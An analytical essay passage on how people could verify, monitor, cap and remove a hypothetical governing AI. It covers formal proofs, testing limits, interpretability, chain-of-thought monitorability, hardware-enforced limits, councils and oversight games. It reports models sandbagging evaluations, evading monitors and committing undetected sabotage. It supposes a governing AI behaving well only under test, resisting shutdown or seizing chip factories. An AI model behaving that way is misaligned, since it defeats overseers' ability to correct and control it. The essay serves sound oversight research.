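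But CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, points out that engineers want to know about one particular program, not every program, and can write it so that its behaviour is easy to prove. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) also notes that an algorithm may still determine whether some programs halt.

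Alfonseca and colleagues know this, so they also assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, which would mean that verifying it requires verifying every program. They think *formal verification*, which means proving that software meets a precise requirement, works only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They don't think it would work for a machine that has to deal with epidemics and poverty.

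CSER replies that builders could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. They may not even need that restriction, because programmers can prove that an operating system will keep every program it runs within the memory allotted to it, including programs they have never seen. The proof covers the limits the system enforces, not what each program does within them. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core with this kind of proof. It withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The Nanny's builders might likewise prove that nothing it runs can ever use more than a fixed number of processors, but they could not prove a similar limit on "actions a strong majority would oppose".

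The theorem also does not apply to a checker that may answer "not proved". Such a checker can approve only the programs it has proved safe, but it will reject some harmless ones. Rejecting a harmless program does little damage if the program is an optional upgrade, and much more if it is a response to a plague.

So neither result rules out a governing AI that can be proved to keep its restraints, but its builders would have to design it for such a proof from the start. If outsiders received a finished machine that wasn't designed this way, they might never find a proof, however well it behaved. CSER also warns that a program can be predictable in principle and still be too complex for anyone to foresee what it will do.

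### Guaranteed safe AI

About a quarter of the bridges that engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, cite these figures in the first statement of a research programme that would put AI on a similar footing. Omohundro, who argued that AI systems would protect their goals, is a co-author. A guaranteed safe AI would have three parts besides the AI itself:

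- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least puts a reliable upper limit on the chance that it does not.

The AI's outputs would take effect only after the verifier had approved them. One of the paper's examples comes close to a restraint on the Nanny. In it, an AI allocates a data centre's computing time among its customers, and the specification includes any legal cap on computation. Such a cap is fairly easy to write mathematically.

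This approach suits people who are much less intelligent than the machine they are checking, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that was extremely hard to find. Nobody would have to trust the Nanny, even if it produced the proof itself. People could also debate a public specification before the Nanny took office. They would still need to understand what the proof establishes. Ammann observes that as AI systems write longer proofs, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to read closely.

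Harm is much harder to specify than a cap on computation. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need a formal definition of harm and a model of the world detailed enough to predict the effects of each piece of advice. They could instead require that it never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs. A simpler measure of harm may fail once a capable system optimises for that measure. If the specification counted only the injuries that hospitals record, a Nanny could satisfy it by keeping injured people out of hospital.

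The builders might therefore be able to prove that the Nanny keeps some of its restraints, but not that it is good for people. They can express a limit on processors or an expiry date in numbers, but would find this much harder for the duty to end scarcity or the inhibition that depends on what most humans would oppose.

The world model is another difficulty. Alfonseca and colleagues might object that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that if an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That seems right, but humans might still be unable to read such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable. They suggest proving that the specification holds for a range of things people might do. This approach suits a limit on processors,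 which should hold whatever people do.

A small chance of error in the world model also adds up over a long term of office. If the model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps guarantees safety only with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is a day and the chance of error is one in 100,000, the guarantee falls to about 48% over 200 years, or 73,000 days. Keeping it at 95% would require a daily chance of error of about one in 1.4 million.

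Dalrymple and colleagues propose to approve an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. With the same daily error, the guarantee for a single year is 99.6%. Renewal helps if people use it to correct the world model. Without corrections, 200 such years in a row bring the guarantee back to 48%. Monitors could also compare the model's predictions with events and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. The backup is necessary because some machines are dangerous to switch off suddenly. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a moving self-driving car, and a Nanny containing an epidemic would be another example.

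After each upgrade, outsiders would need a new proof that the AI still keeps its restraints. Checking each version separately would at least let them avoid the Löbian obstacle, which arises when an agent has to verify its own successor.

### What the programme has achieved since 2024

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding this work in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. The original plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified checker, by showing frontier AI doing valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA later changed the plan in stages and published a revised version in May 2026. According to Ammann, who now directs the programme, AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on such checkers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million out of adapting AI models and into building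 tools that AI systems can use to write and check proofs.

It also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its first priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, lists eight projects that share £22 million. They will test whether AI can help prove the correctness of software and hardware that people actually use. Their targets include the code on millions of Android phones and the containment of AI agents. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes the work as a series of eight-week sprints, so that the teams can adjust their ambitions as the tools improve.

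These projects aim to prove that a system's behaviour "is confined to its specification" (ARIA, 2026). This could put strong limits on a governing AI, perhaps fairly soon, because the main obstacle has been the human effort that long proofs require. It does little to advance a formal definition of harm to humanity. Ammann also points out that anyone who did not produce the proof needs a way to know that it applies to the system in question. For example, the Nanny's builders could publish a valid proof about one program and run another.

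### A million clean tests

Testers can put the Nanny in a situation where it might break a restraint and see what it does, without defining harm in advance or modeling the whole world. If a million such tests produce no violations, the Nanny's true rate of violations may be zero, or it may be just low enough for the tests to miss.

If the violation rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a million tests, this chance is 5% when *p* is about 3 in a million. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing at least one violation is more than 95%. Statisticians therefore call 3 in a million the 95% upper bound on the rate when a million tests show no violations.

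That sounds excellent, but a governing AI makes a great many decisions. At 10,000 relevant decisions a day, the Nanny would make 730 million in 200 years. A rate of 3 in a million would then mean about 2,200 violations, or nearly one a month. More tests lower the bound in proportion:

| Tests without a violation | 95% upper bound on the rate | Violations that this rate would produce in 200 years |
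|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 in a million | About 2,200 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | About 22 |
| 10 billion | 3 in 10 billion | About 0.2 |
| 43 billion | 0.7 in 10 billion | About 0.05 |

At the rate in the last row, the Nanny would have a 95% chance of completing its term without a violation. Testers could finish the 43 billion tests in about seven weeks by running 10,000 copies of the software, each facing one test a second.

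The Nanny's conduct in office would also count as evidence, if outsiders could tell when it broke a rule. After a century with no violations, people could be 95% confident only that the underlying rate would produce, on average, no more than about three violations in the next century. The same limit applies to a clean record of any length, because the upper bound on the violation rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

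All these figures hold only if the tests resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely. Once other drivers are used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and then the result no longer applies. A governing AI would change its surroundings far more than a car does, and nobody today could set a realistic test for the decisions it will face in year 150. Testing misses problems even in present systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

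A rate averaged over all decisions is also weak evidence about the rare ones. The Nanny has to hand over power only once, and it could fail to do so even if it dealt correctly with 730 million other matters.

The figures also assume that the Nanny behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Suppose people initially see a 50% chance that it is reliable, a 49% chance that it breaks its rules often enough for the tests to reveal it, and a 1% chance that it recognises tests and breaks the rules only outside them. A million clean tests rule out the second possibility. The chance that the Nanny is reliable rises to 98%, but the chance that it is deceiving its testers also rises, from 1% to 2%, and further clean tests won't lower it.

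A dishonest developer could plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) on GPT-6 Astra reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught.

Inspectors could hide tests among real decisions so that the machine could not tell which was which. This works well for a system in a laboratory, but it would be much harder with the Nanny, whose worldwide surveillance would show it the inspectors preparing their tests. Test results are also weak evidence of how the Nanny would behave after an upgrade, because the upgraded Nanny is, strictly speaking, a new system.

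### Reading the machine's reasoning

An AI that behaves well only when tested has to work out, somewhere in its reasoning, whether it is being tested. Inspectors who could read that reasoning might catch it doing so. They could examine the numerical activity inside the model, which *interpretability* research studies, or read its *chain of thought*, the text in which many current models reason before they answer.

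Interpretability researchers can already find errors in a model's account of its own reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the one. The researchers' method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and these were short prompts. A decision about whether a laboratory may build the Nanny's successor would involve far more computation.

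Marks and colleagues, also mostly at Anthropic, came closer to a real inspection in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the aim was. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. This suggests that outsiders would need similar access to a governing AI, not just the right to question it. The study also shows that investigators can find a hidden aim when there is one. Establishing that there is none is harder, because a team that finds nothing may have overlooked something.

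A chain of thought is much easier to read, but it may leave out important parts of the model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Training can make the omissions worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues found that a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it.

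Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. GPT-6 Astra became an example of this fragility in September 2026, when OpenAI reported that its *monitorability* was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This means that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information when it misbehaves, according to the definition quoted in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*. The decline appeared both in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in those where researchers encouraged the model to evade monitoring. When encouraged to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes committed sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

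Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought much better than earlier models could. The trade publication Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of this ability and Sol scored 16.1%. OpenAI had previously been reassured by the finding that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought.

The same results are partly reassuring. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra conceals messages in ordinary-looking text, so Astra may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Most of the evasion happened because researchers asked for it. Astra also broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did.

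However, Astra appeared to behave better just as its reasoning became harder to monitor, so monitors may have missed more of its violations. If a monitor catches 90% of an older model's violations but only 45% of a newer model's, the number of reported violations will halve even if both models misbehave equally often. This probably doesn't explain all of Astra's improvement, since a monitor can detect many forbidden actions whatever the model writes. But inspectors of a governing AI would have to measure how much their monitors miss before they could treat a fall in reported violations as evidence of better behavior.

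Astra's architecture may lead to later models whose reasoning is even harder to follow. It uses a looped design, in which information passes through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything down. The experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would follow its precedent and take the technique further, until humans could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

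Such a standard can put a company at a disadvantage, because a rival that ignores it may build a better model. A governing AI without rivals could reason slowly in plain language without that risk, and its builders could require this. The requirement would be another restraint on the AI, which it might have reason to loosen whenever the inventors it supervised seemed to be catching up. While the requirement held, inspectors could learn a good deal about what the Nanny was currently doing. If its chain of thought contained a plan to break a rule, that would be strong evidence against it, much stronger than an innocent chain of thought would be in its favour.

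### Capping the hardware

All these methods require outsiders to understand the machine's behaviour or its mind. A physical limit, such as a cap on computing power, would require less understanding, because people would not have to know whether the Nanny wanted more.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a way to build such limits into AI chips. They have agreements between states in mind, but the mechanism would work the same way for a governing AI:

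1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure together with a second, simpler processor, called the guarantee processor, whose design is public.
2. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor.
3. The guarantee processor signs statements about the chip's work with a secret key. Processors on many chips can combine their records into one statement, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing anything else about the model.
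4. It can also enforce rules, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size.
5. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its key, and it may also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.
6. At regular intervals, such as every three months, the guarantee processor must install an update that the agreed authorities have signed. Otherwise it blocks the chip.

Chips like these could fill the gap that Ammann identified in formal proof, because they could certify which program they were running. They could also cap the size of any model the Nanny trained to replace itself. The required updates might be their most useful feature. The Nanny would need about 800 of them over 200 years. If the authorities withheld one, its chips would stop within three months, and its power would lapse without anyone having to prove that it had done anything wrong.

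The full technology does not exist yet. Petrie and colleagues expect it to take several years to develop, although early versions could use the encryption features of existing chips along with seals and cameras. They want enclosures that can withstand attack by a determined state, but a superhuman AI might be a stronger attacker than any state. The AI might also find it easier to persuade the people who sign the updates than to break the enclosure.

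A governing AI could also become more intelligent under a cap on computing power by improving its algorithms. If it kept up the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues report, after a decade on the same chips it would have the equivalent of about 59,000 times as much computing power. Progress would surely slow at some point, but the Nanny could become much more intelligent before it did. The guarantee processors could count its calculations without detecting how much better it was using them.

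The greatest weakness is in chip production. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to make chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing chips without the guarantee processor. Goertzel's Nanny, with its robots and robot factories, might be able to do the same, and could then exceed the cap without touching any sealed chip.

Rival states might be deterred from doing this. Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to estimate when an agreement would be stable. It would hold, roughly, if a state that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, the race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and victory would be no more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. At these limits, if defeat is worth nothing, breaking the agreement is worth about 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01 times as much as keeping it, so a state would have little to gain. A ruler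 without rivals would be certain to win, which would raise the figure to 1.35. A well-built Nanny might not want dominance for its own sake, but then its goals would be restraining it, and the chips would add little.

The cap could therefore bind a governing AI only as long as humans ran the factories. The builders could try to ensure this by letting the Nanny inspect chip production, which it must do to find rival projects, but forbidding it to operate any plant. Chips wear out, so the Nanny would depend on people for replacements. This might work well in the early years, because so few factories make advanced chips that the Nanny would have trouble hiding that it had seized one or built its own. A slow change in how it interpreted "rapidly", by contrast, might leave no trace. As factories became more automated and the Nanny's robots more numerous, it would need human workers less and could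 build a plant where no inspector would look. Detecting a seizure would also help only if somebody still had the power to respond.

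## Who could check a governing AI and remove it

Proof that a governing AI had broken a restraint would help people only if they could act on it. Suppose inspectors prove that the Nanny is raising its intelligence too quickly, and a human council votes to shut it down. If the Nanny can stop the council, the council can't enforce its vote. If it can't, the Nanny is not a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because a singleton can prevent threats to its own existence.

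The contradiction disappears if the singleton is the whole arrangement, including the council, as in Bostrom's democratic world republic. Nobody outside the arrangement could threaten it, but inside it the council would stand above the Nanny, as a parliament stands above a prime minister it can dismiss. The council would then hold the final authority, so the Nanny would no longer be a governing AI in the strict sense. A governing AI in that sense can't have a checker able to remove it, and anyone who prefers to have the checker must explain what would keep the checker honest.

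### The regress of guardians

The Roman poet Juvenal thought it useless to guard an unfaithful wife, because the guards could not be trusted either. If a second guard watches the first, somebody has to watch the second, and so on without end. Plato had been more optimistic some five centuries earlier. In his *Republic*, Glaucon calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his Nobel lecture in economics, argued that the chain of guards can be short. He treats rules as a game in which the players can also make illegal moves. Enforcement succeeds if illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones, and a guardian who has good reason to stay within the rules needs no further guardian. Hurwicz describes several ways to achieve this:

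- A physical device can do the job without any guard, like the spikes that slash a driver's tyres at the wrong exit of a car park.
- Some people, whom he calls "intervenors", have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or standing to discipline others.
- Voters can dismiss elected supervisors, who therefore have a reason to keep lower officials honest.
- Guards can watch one another in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3.

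Guardians may be able to stop abuse even if they are selfish. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors. Higher judicial officials caught them in a sting operation, probably to advance their own careers.

These solutions assume that each guardian can affect the one it watches. Hurwicz says the circle works if watching succeeds in producing honest behaviour. If the Nanny is guard 1, the circle fails because guard 2 could not restrain it, although the Nanny could police guard 3 very well. Voters are useful guardians only if an official who loses an election must leave office. The remaining options are a physical device, such as the chips that stop without a signed update, and an intervenor. To argue that a well-built AI would keep its own goals is to treat the Nanny as an intervenor, which is what Glaucon assumed about Plato's guardians.

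### Why a ruler would keep a promise

A ruler whom nobody can force to keep a promise may still keep it if breaking it would harm the ruler's own interests. Economists call a promise credible if the person who makes it will have a reason to keep it when the time comes.

The Stuart kings of England made many promises that were not credible. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. He paid the interest but refused to repay the loan, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) explains why people became willing to lend after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. Parliament gained firm control over new taxes and the right to audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges as he pleased. Government debt rose from about £1 million in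 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

According to North and Weingast, the king kept to this settlement because the threat of removal was believable after Charles I and James II had both lost the throne, and because Parliament granted him enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France. Parliament could not simply act as the king once had, since only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could approve it, and independent courts could protect property against both.

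North and Weingast doubt that a ruler's wish for a good reputation is enough by itself to make him keep agreements. Rulers tend to break agreements when they are fighting for survival, because future loans matter little to a king who may soon lose power. They also break them when they find a better source of money. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late 13th century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale.

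In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) uses a mathematical model to show why even an autocrat benefits from supporters who can bring him down. In the model, a ruler collects an income from an island and needs captains to fight challengers, who arrive at random. He promises the captains part of his income, but after each victory he is tempted to keep it all.

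If the captains never talk to one another, he can cheat them one at a time. If they meet regularly at his court, they can all desert him as soon as he cheats one of them. Suppose his income is *R* a year, the captains' total pay is *W*, challengers arrive at an average rate of *λ* a year, he beats each one with probability *p* if the captains support him, and he discounts future income at a rate *δ*. He then compares two values:

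1. If he pays the captains, his rule is worth (*R* − *W*) / (*δ* + *λ*(1 − *p*)).
2. If he cheats them, he keeps the whole income until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth *R* / (*δ* + *λ*).
3. He has a reason to pay only if the first value is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to *W*/*R* ≤ *λp* / (*δ* + *λ*).

The last expression gives the largest share of his income that he can credibly promise. With a discount rate of 5% and an even chance in each battle, it depends on how often challengers arrive:

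| Average time between challengers | Largest share the ruler can credibly promise |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 40% |
| 20 years | 25% |
| 100 years | 8% |
| 1,000 years | 1% |
| No challengers ever | 0% |

In Myerson's model, a ruler who will never face a challenge can't make credible promises, because his captains can't hurt him by leaving. Myerson assumes that every regime eventually needs active support against some outside threat. He treats rulers like Stalin and Ivan the Terrible, who terrorised their own courtiers, as exceptions who stopped their supporters from coordinating against them.

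A governing AI could be a more extreme exception. Its robots could produce what it needed and do its fighting, so it would not depend on taxes or on people's willingness to work or fight. Its job would include preventing challengers from arising, and its surveillance would make it hard for anyone to organise a desertion. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain dictators only when they give other elites access to the state, strengthen potential challengers and limit the dictator's discretion over power and resources. By that standard, a council that met with the Nanny every month but controlled nothing the Nanny needed would not restrain it.

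The model can apply even to a well-built Nanny that isn't greedy, because it requires only that a ruler gain, by its own standards, from breaking its word. For the Nanny, that gain could be lives saved. If it could save more people by staying past year 200, its promise to leave would be no more credible than James's promise to repay, unless it valued leaving on time for its own sake.

The builders could also keep the Nanny dependent on human-run chip factories and signed updates. Edward's example suggests that they would have to block every substitute. The dependence would also remove some of the protection against threats that supremacy offers, because anyone who seized the factories or signing keys could blackmail the Nanny.

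### Five possible checkers

Myerson observes that supporters have the most influence before a ruler takes power, because he can't yet motivate them with threats alone. Likewise, the builders would have to install any check on the Nanny before launch. There are at least five candidates:

| Checker | What it could see | What it could do | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public majority | Daily life and whatever news reaches people | Vote, protest, refuse to cooperate | Persuasion, selective information |
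| Human council with shutdown authority | What its own inspectors find | Withhold updates or cut the power | Bribes, threats, control over appointments |
| Separate AI systems | Perhaps as much as the governing AI, if they had their own sensors | Raise an alarm, block orders, use force | Hacking, collusion, shared error |
| Clean copies of the governing AI | Only what somebody tells them | Give a verdict | Slanted briefings, mistakes in the original |
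| Fixed end of term | Nothing | End the AI's power on a set date | Reinterpretation, renewal, a puppet successor |

A public majority has the best claim to legitimacy, but millions of people find it hard to act together. Myerson argues that a ruler's authority can rest on little more than each person's expectation that others will obey. An election can change everyone's expectations on the same day. That can remove a ruler who needs people to carry out his orders, but a vote against a ruler with robots would need a mechanism to enforce it, such as chips that stop running unless an independently counted vote renews their licence.

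A council could act much faster, but its small size makes it easier to capture. Suppose it has nine members and needs *k* votes to shut the Nanny down. The Nanny can block a shutdown by controlling 10 − *k* members, and a hostile group can force one by controlling *k*. Changing *k* therefore makes one kind of capture harder and the other easier. If the council needs five votes, each side has to capture five members. If it needs three, the Nanny has to capture seven, but the hostile group has to capture only three.

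The builders could reduce this difficulty by setting different voting thresholds for different decisions. A pause of a few days does limited damage if simpler systems keep hospitals and disease monitoring running, so three votes might be enough. A change to the Nanny's goals could be permanent, so it might require eight votes and the agreement of another body. Without a second body to check it, the council could use its authority over the Nanny to rule everyone else. The division of powers in England after 1688 had a similar purpose.

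The council would also need to be able to use its authority without the Nanny's help. Rost argues that an override must not require abilities beyond those of the body that holds it. The council could cut the power to a data centre, but it might not be able to judge whether the Nanny had good reasons for an obscure economic policy.

Rost worries that several checks could fail together if a governing AI were so intelligent that nobody could judge its performance. Overseers hold a central bank accountable through published information, questions that its officials have to answer, and the power to replace those officials. These checks are fairly independent, so a secretive bank may still have to answer to a legislature. But all three depend on overseers who can judge how well the bank is doing.

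Separate AI systems might be able to judge the Nanny. But a system strong enough to remove the Nanny would probably be strong enough to replace it, so the builders would face the same problem with the new system. Hurwicz's circle suggests dividing the means of power. One AI could run the robots and another could inspect the chip factories, while people signed the updates that both needed. Rost thinks mutual checks among several AIs might prevent a single failure from bringing down the whole system. The AIs might still make a deal at humanity's expense, or share a fault because they came from the same developer.

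Clean copies can't remove a governing AI, but they could make a council less afraid to do so. If the only alternative to the Nanny were chaos, the council might tolerate serious violations. If a copy from launch day were kept in a vault that the Nanny didn't control, the council could put that copy in charge for a few months while it investigated. Like any reset, this would work better against drift than against a mistake in the original design.

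If a governing AI's term has a fixed end, people don't have to win an argument with a superhuman opponent to remove it. Human leaders have often found ways around term limits, so the builders would want a mechanism that didn't depend on how the AI interpreted the date. Chips that expire would meet that need, but they would be dangerous if no successor were ready. In that case, a clean copy of the AI could serve as caretaker, although its chips would need an expiry date too.

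### Weaker systems overseeing stronger ones

A governing AI will probably be more capable than whoever checks it, whether people or older AI systems that people have had time to test. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies how the chance of successful oversight falls as the capability gap widens. Max Tegmark, who described the gatekeeper, is a co-author.

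Language models played four games in which a Guard tries to stop a Houdini from evading oversight. For each game, every model received two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini. If the Houdini's rating is *D* points higher than the Guard's, the Guard wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)). With a 400-point difference, the Guard has a one in eleven chance of winning.

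Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to each model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. This let them estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which side of an argument is correct | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the hidden killer | 13.5% |
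| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains hidden malicious behaviour | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks much better than the others, but a coin toss would also pick the correct side half the time. Success rates fall further when the gap is wider.

In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. Greater ability also helped Guards more than Houdinis in Mafia. It helped Houdinis more only in Backdoor Code, and even there stronger Houdinis mainly wrote backdoors that worked more often, without hiding them any better. Engels and colleagues conclude that people should look for forms of oversight in which intelligence helps the overseer more than the system it oversees.

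They also studied *nested oversight*, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one, and so on. The Nanny might use such a chain to approve its successor. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Suppose the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability, each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating, and the two sides are evenly matched when their ability is equal. A single check across the whole gap succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two checks of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time, but both succeed only about 6% of the time, which is worse than the single check.

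Suppose the game favours the overseer, so that a Guard has a 300-point advantage over an equally able Houdini. A single check succeeds 36% of the time, two steps 41% and three steps 38%. Nesting helps a little here, but past a certain point additional steps lower the success rate.

The games are rather artificial. In Wargames, the escaping AI and its monitor each submitted five actions a month for five simulated months, and another language model narrated the results and decided whether the AI had escaped. In 12% of the transcripts, this narrator invented the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play. The backdoors were often obvious to humans, and the debate format assumes the debaters won't work together to deceive the judge. Real overseers could also inspect a system many times and use tools the Guards did not have.

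Even so, these figures fall far short of ordinary safety standards. Engels and colleagues mention that American nuclear reactors must have a yearly chance of core damage below one in 10,000. The games also test only whether an overseer can outwit its opponent, and a governing AI that lost such a contest might still control all the robots.

### Whether most people would object

The Nanny's goals give the public a check on it by inhibiting it from taking actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose. If a strong majority means two-thirds, this inhibition would still allow the Nanny to do something that 60% of humanity opposed.

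In the discussion under Althaus's post, jimrandomh objected that people's answer depends more on how an action is presented than on the action itself, and the Nanny could choose the presentation. It could also take actions too complicated for people to understand, and a majority would quite likely come to trust it so much that they objected to nothing.

The builders could replace the Nanny's estimate with a real vote by randomly chosen panels. The Nanny would explain a proposal to one panel, and an independent team would present the case against it to another. If 35% of the first panel and 75% of the second opposed it, the Nanny would have to treat it as opposed. Both panels would first answer factual questions about the proposal. If most members couldn't answer them, the Nanny would have to explain the proposal better or drop it. The panels could also vote once a year on the combined effect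 of the Nanny's actions, to prevent it from splitting an objectionable plan into harmless-looking pieces.

Excessive trust is harder to correct. Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. An independent team could test the panels in a similar way, by mixing a few harmful proposals with the real ones. If a panel approved them, its other approvals would not count. This would show whether people were still paying attention, at least for harms that the team could recognise, though a superhuman Nanny might know of others. The panels could also veto something beneficial because its critics had presented it unfairly, so the procedure would suit major changes to the Nanny's powers better than urgent medical decisions.

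### Who may correct the machine

The Nanny's duty to be open-minded about whether it had misread its goals looked like a "security hole" to jimrandomh. A process that lets people correct a wrong interpretation could also let them replace a right one, and it is very hard to design a process that allows only corrections. For example, a group that wanted to build a forbidden AI might argue persuasively that the ban had never covered its method.

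He thought the clause might work if the Nanny took suggestions only from a trustworthy group of exceptionally good thinkers, provided they kept their sanity and values despite extreme old age. Their age matters because the Nanny is supposed to end involuntary death, so the original advisers might still be serving in year 200. If younger people replaced them, somebody would have to choose the replacements, and the Nanny could influence the choice.

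Another repair is for the Nanny to act faster on corrections that narrow its powers than on those that widen them. If the advisers said it was interpreting its powers too broadly, it would stop the disputed conduct immediately while others reviewed the case. A suggestion that its powers were broader than it thought would need a long delay, a public vote and the agreement of clean copies. The same safeguards would apply to any suggestion that loosened a ban on dangerous technology. The immediate stop would also need a time limit, since a hostile group might use a series of false alarms to keep the Nanny from acting while the group released a virus.

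Publicity would also make abuse harder. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, suggests a rule for changing the document in which Anthropic describes the character and conduct it wants from its AI model Claude. Before any change, the company would consult Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helped write the document, and the latest version of Claude Opus, and it would say publicly if it overrode either of them. Under a similar rule for the Nanny, the people in charge could still make a bad correction, but everyone would know which warnings they had ignored.

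### Power that nobody can take back

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between gradually letting AI do more on its own and giving it high-stakes power that people can't take back. It treats the second as a much larger step that calls for extreme caution, and says Anthropic wants to avoid such decisions for now wherever possible. It also warns that people might make them unwisely or by accident. This position comes close to rejecting Goertzel's plan.

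Anthropic also wants Claude to provide some of the resistance that Myerson's captains provide. AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help someone seize power illegitimately, so the constitution asks Claude to refuse too, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including correction and shutdown.

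Claude's constitution is a company's instructions for its own product. It covers Claude's mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. An AI built to govern is very unlikely to be a general-access model. Anthropic also expects to revise the document in important ways, so it is a poor guarantee of what the company will allow in ten years.

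The warning about accidents applies even to a governing AI with a working off-switch. Suppose the council can shut the Nanny down at any time but never does. After 50 years the Nanny runs the hospitals, power grids and food supply, and hardly anyone remembers how to run them without it. A shutdown would now kill so many people that the council would not dare to order one, so the Nanny's power has become irrevocable in practice without anyone deciding to make it so.

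Regular practice could prevent this. Each year, people in one region might run their own services for a month without the Nanny, while the worldwide ban on dangerous technology stayed in force. If they couldn't cope, the council would know to train people before the Nanny became impossible to replace. The Nanny might cooperate with every exercise and still resist a real attempt to remove it, but people who had practised would at least know how to live without it.
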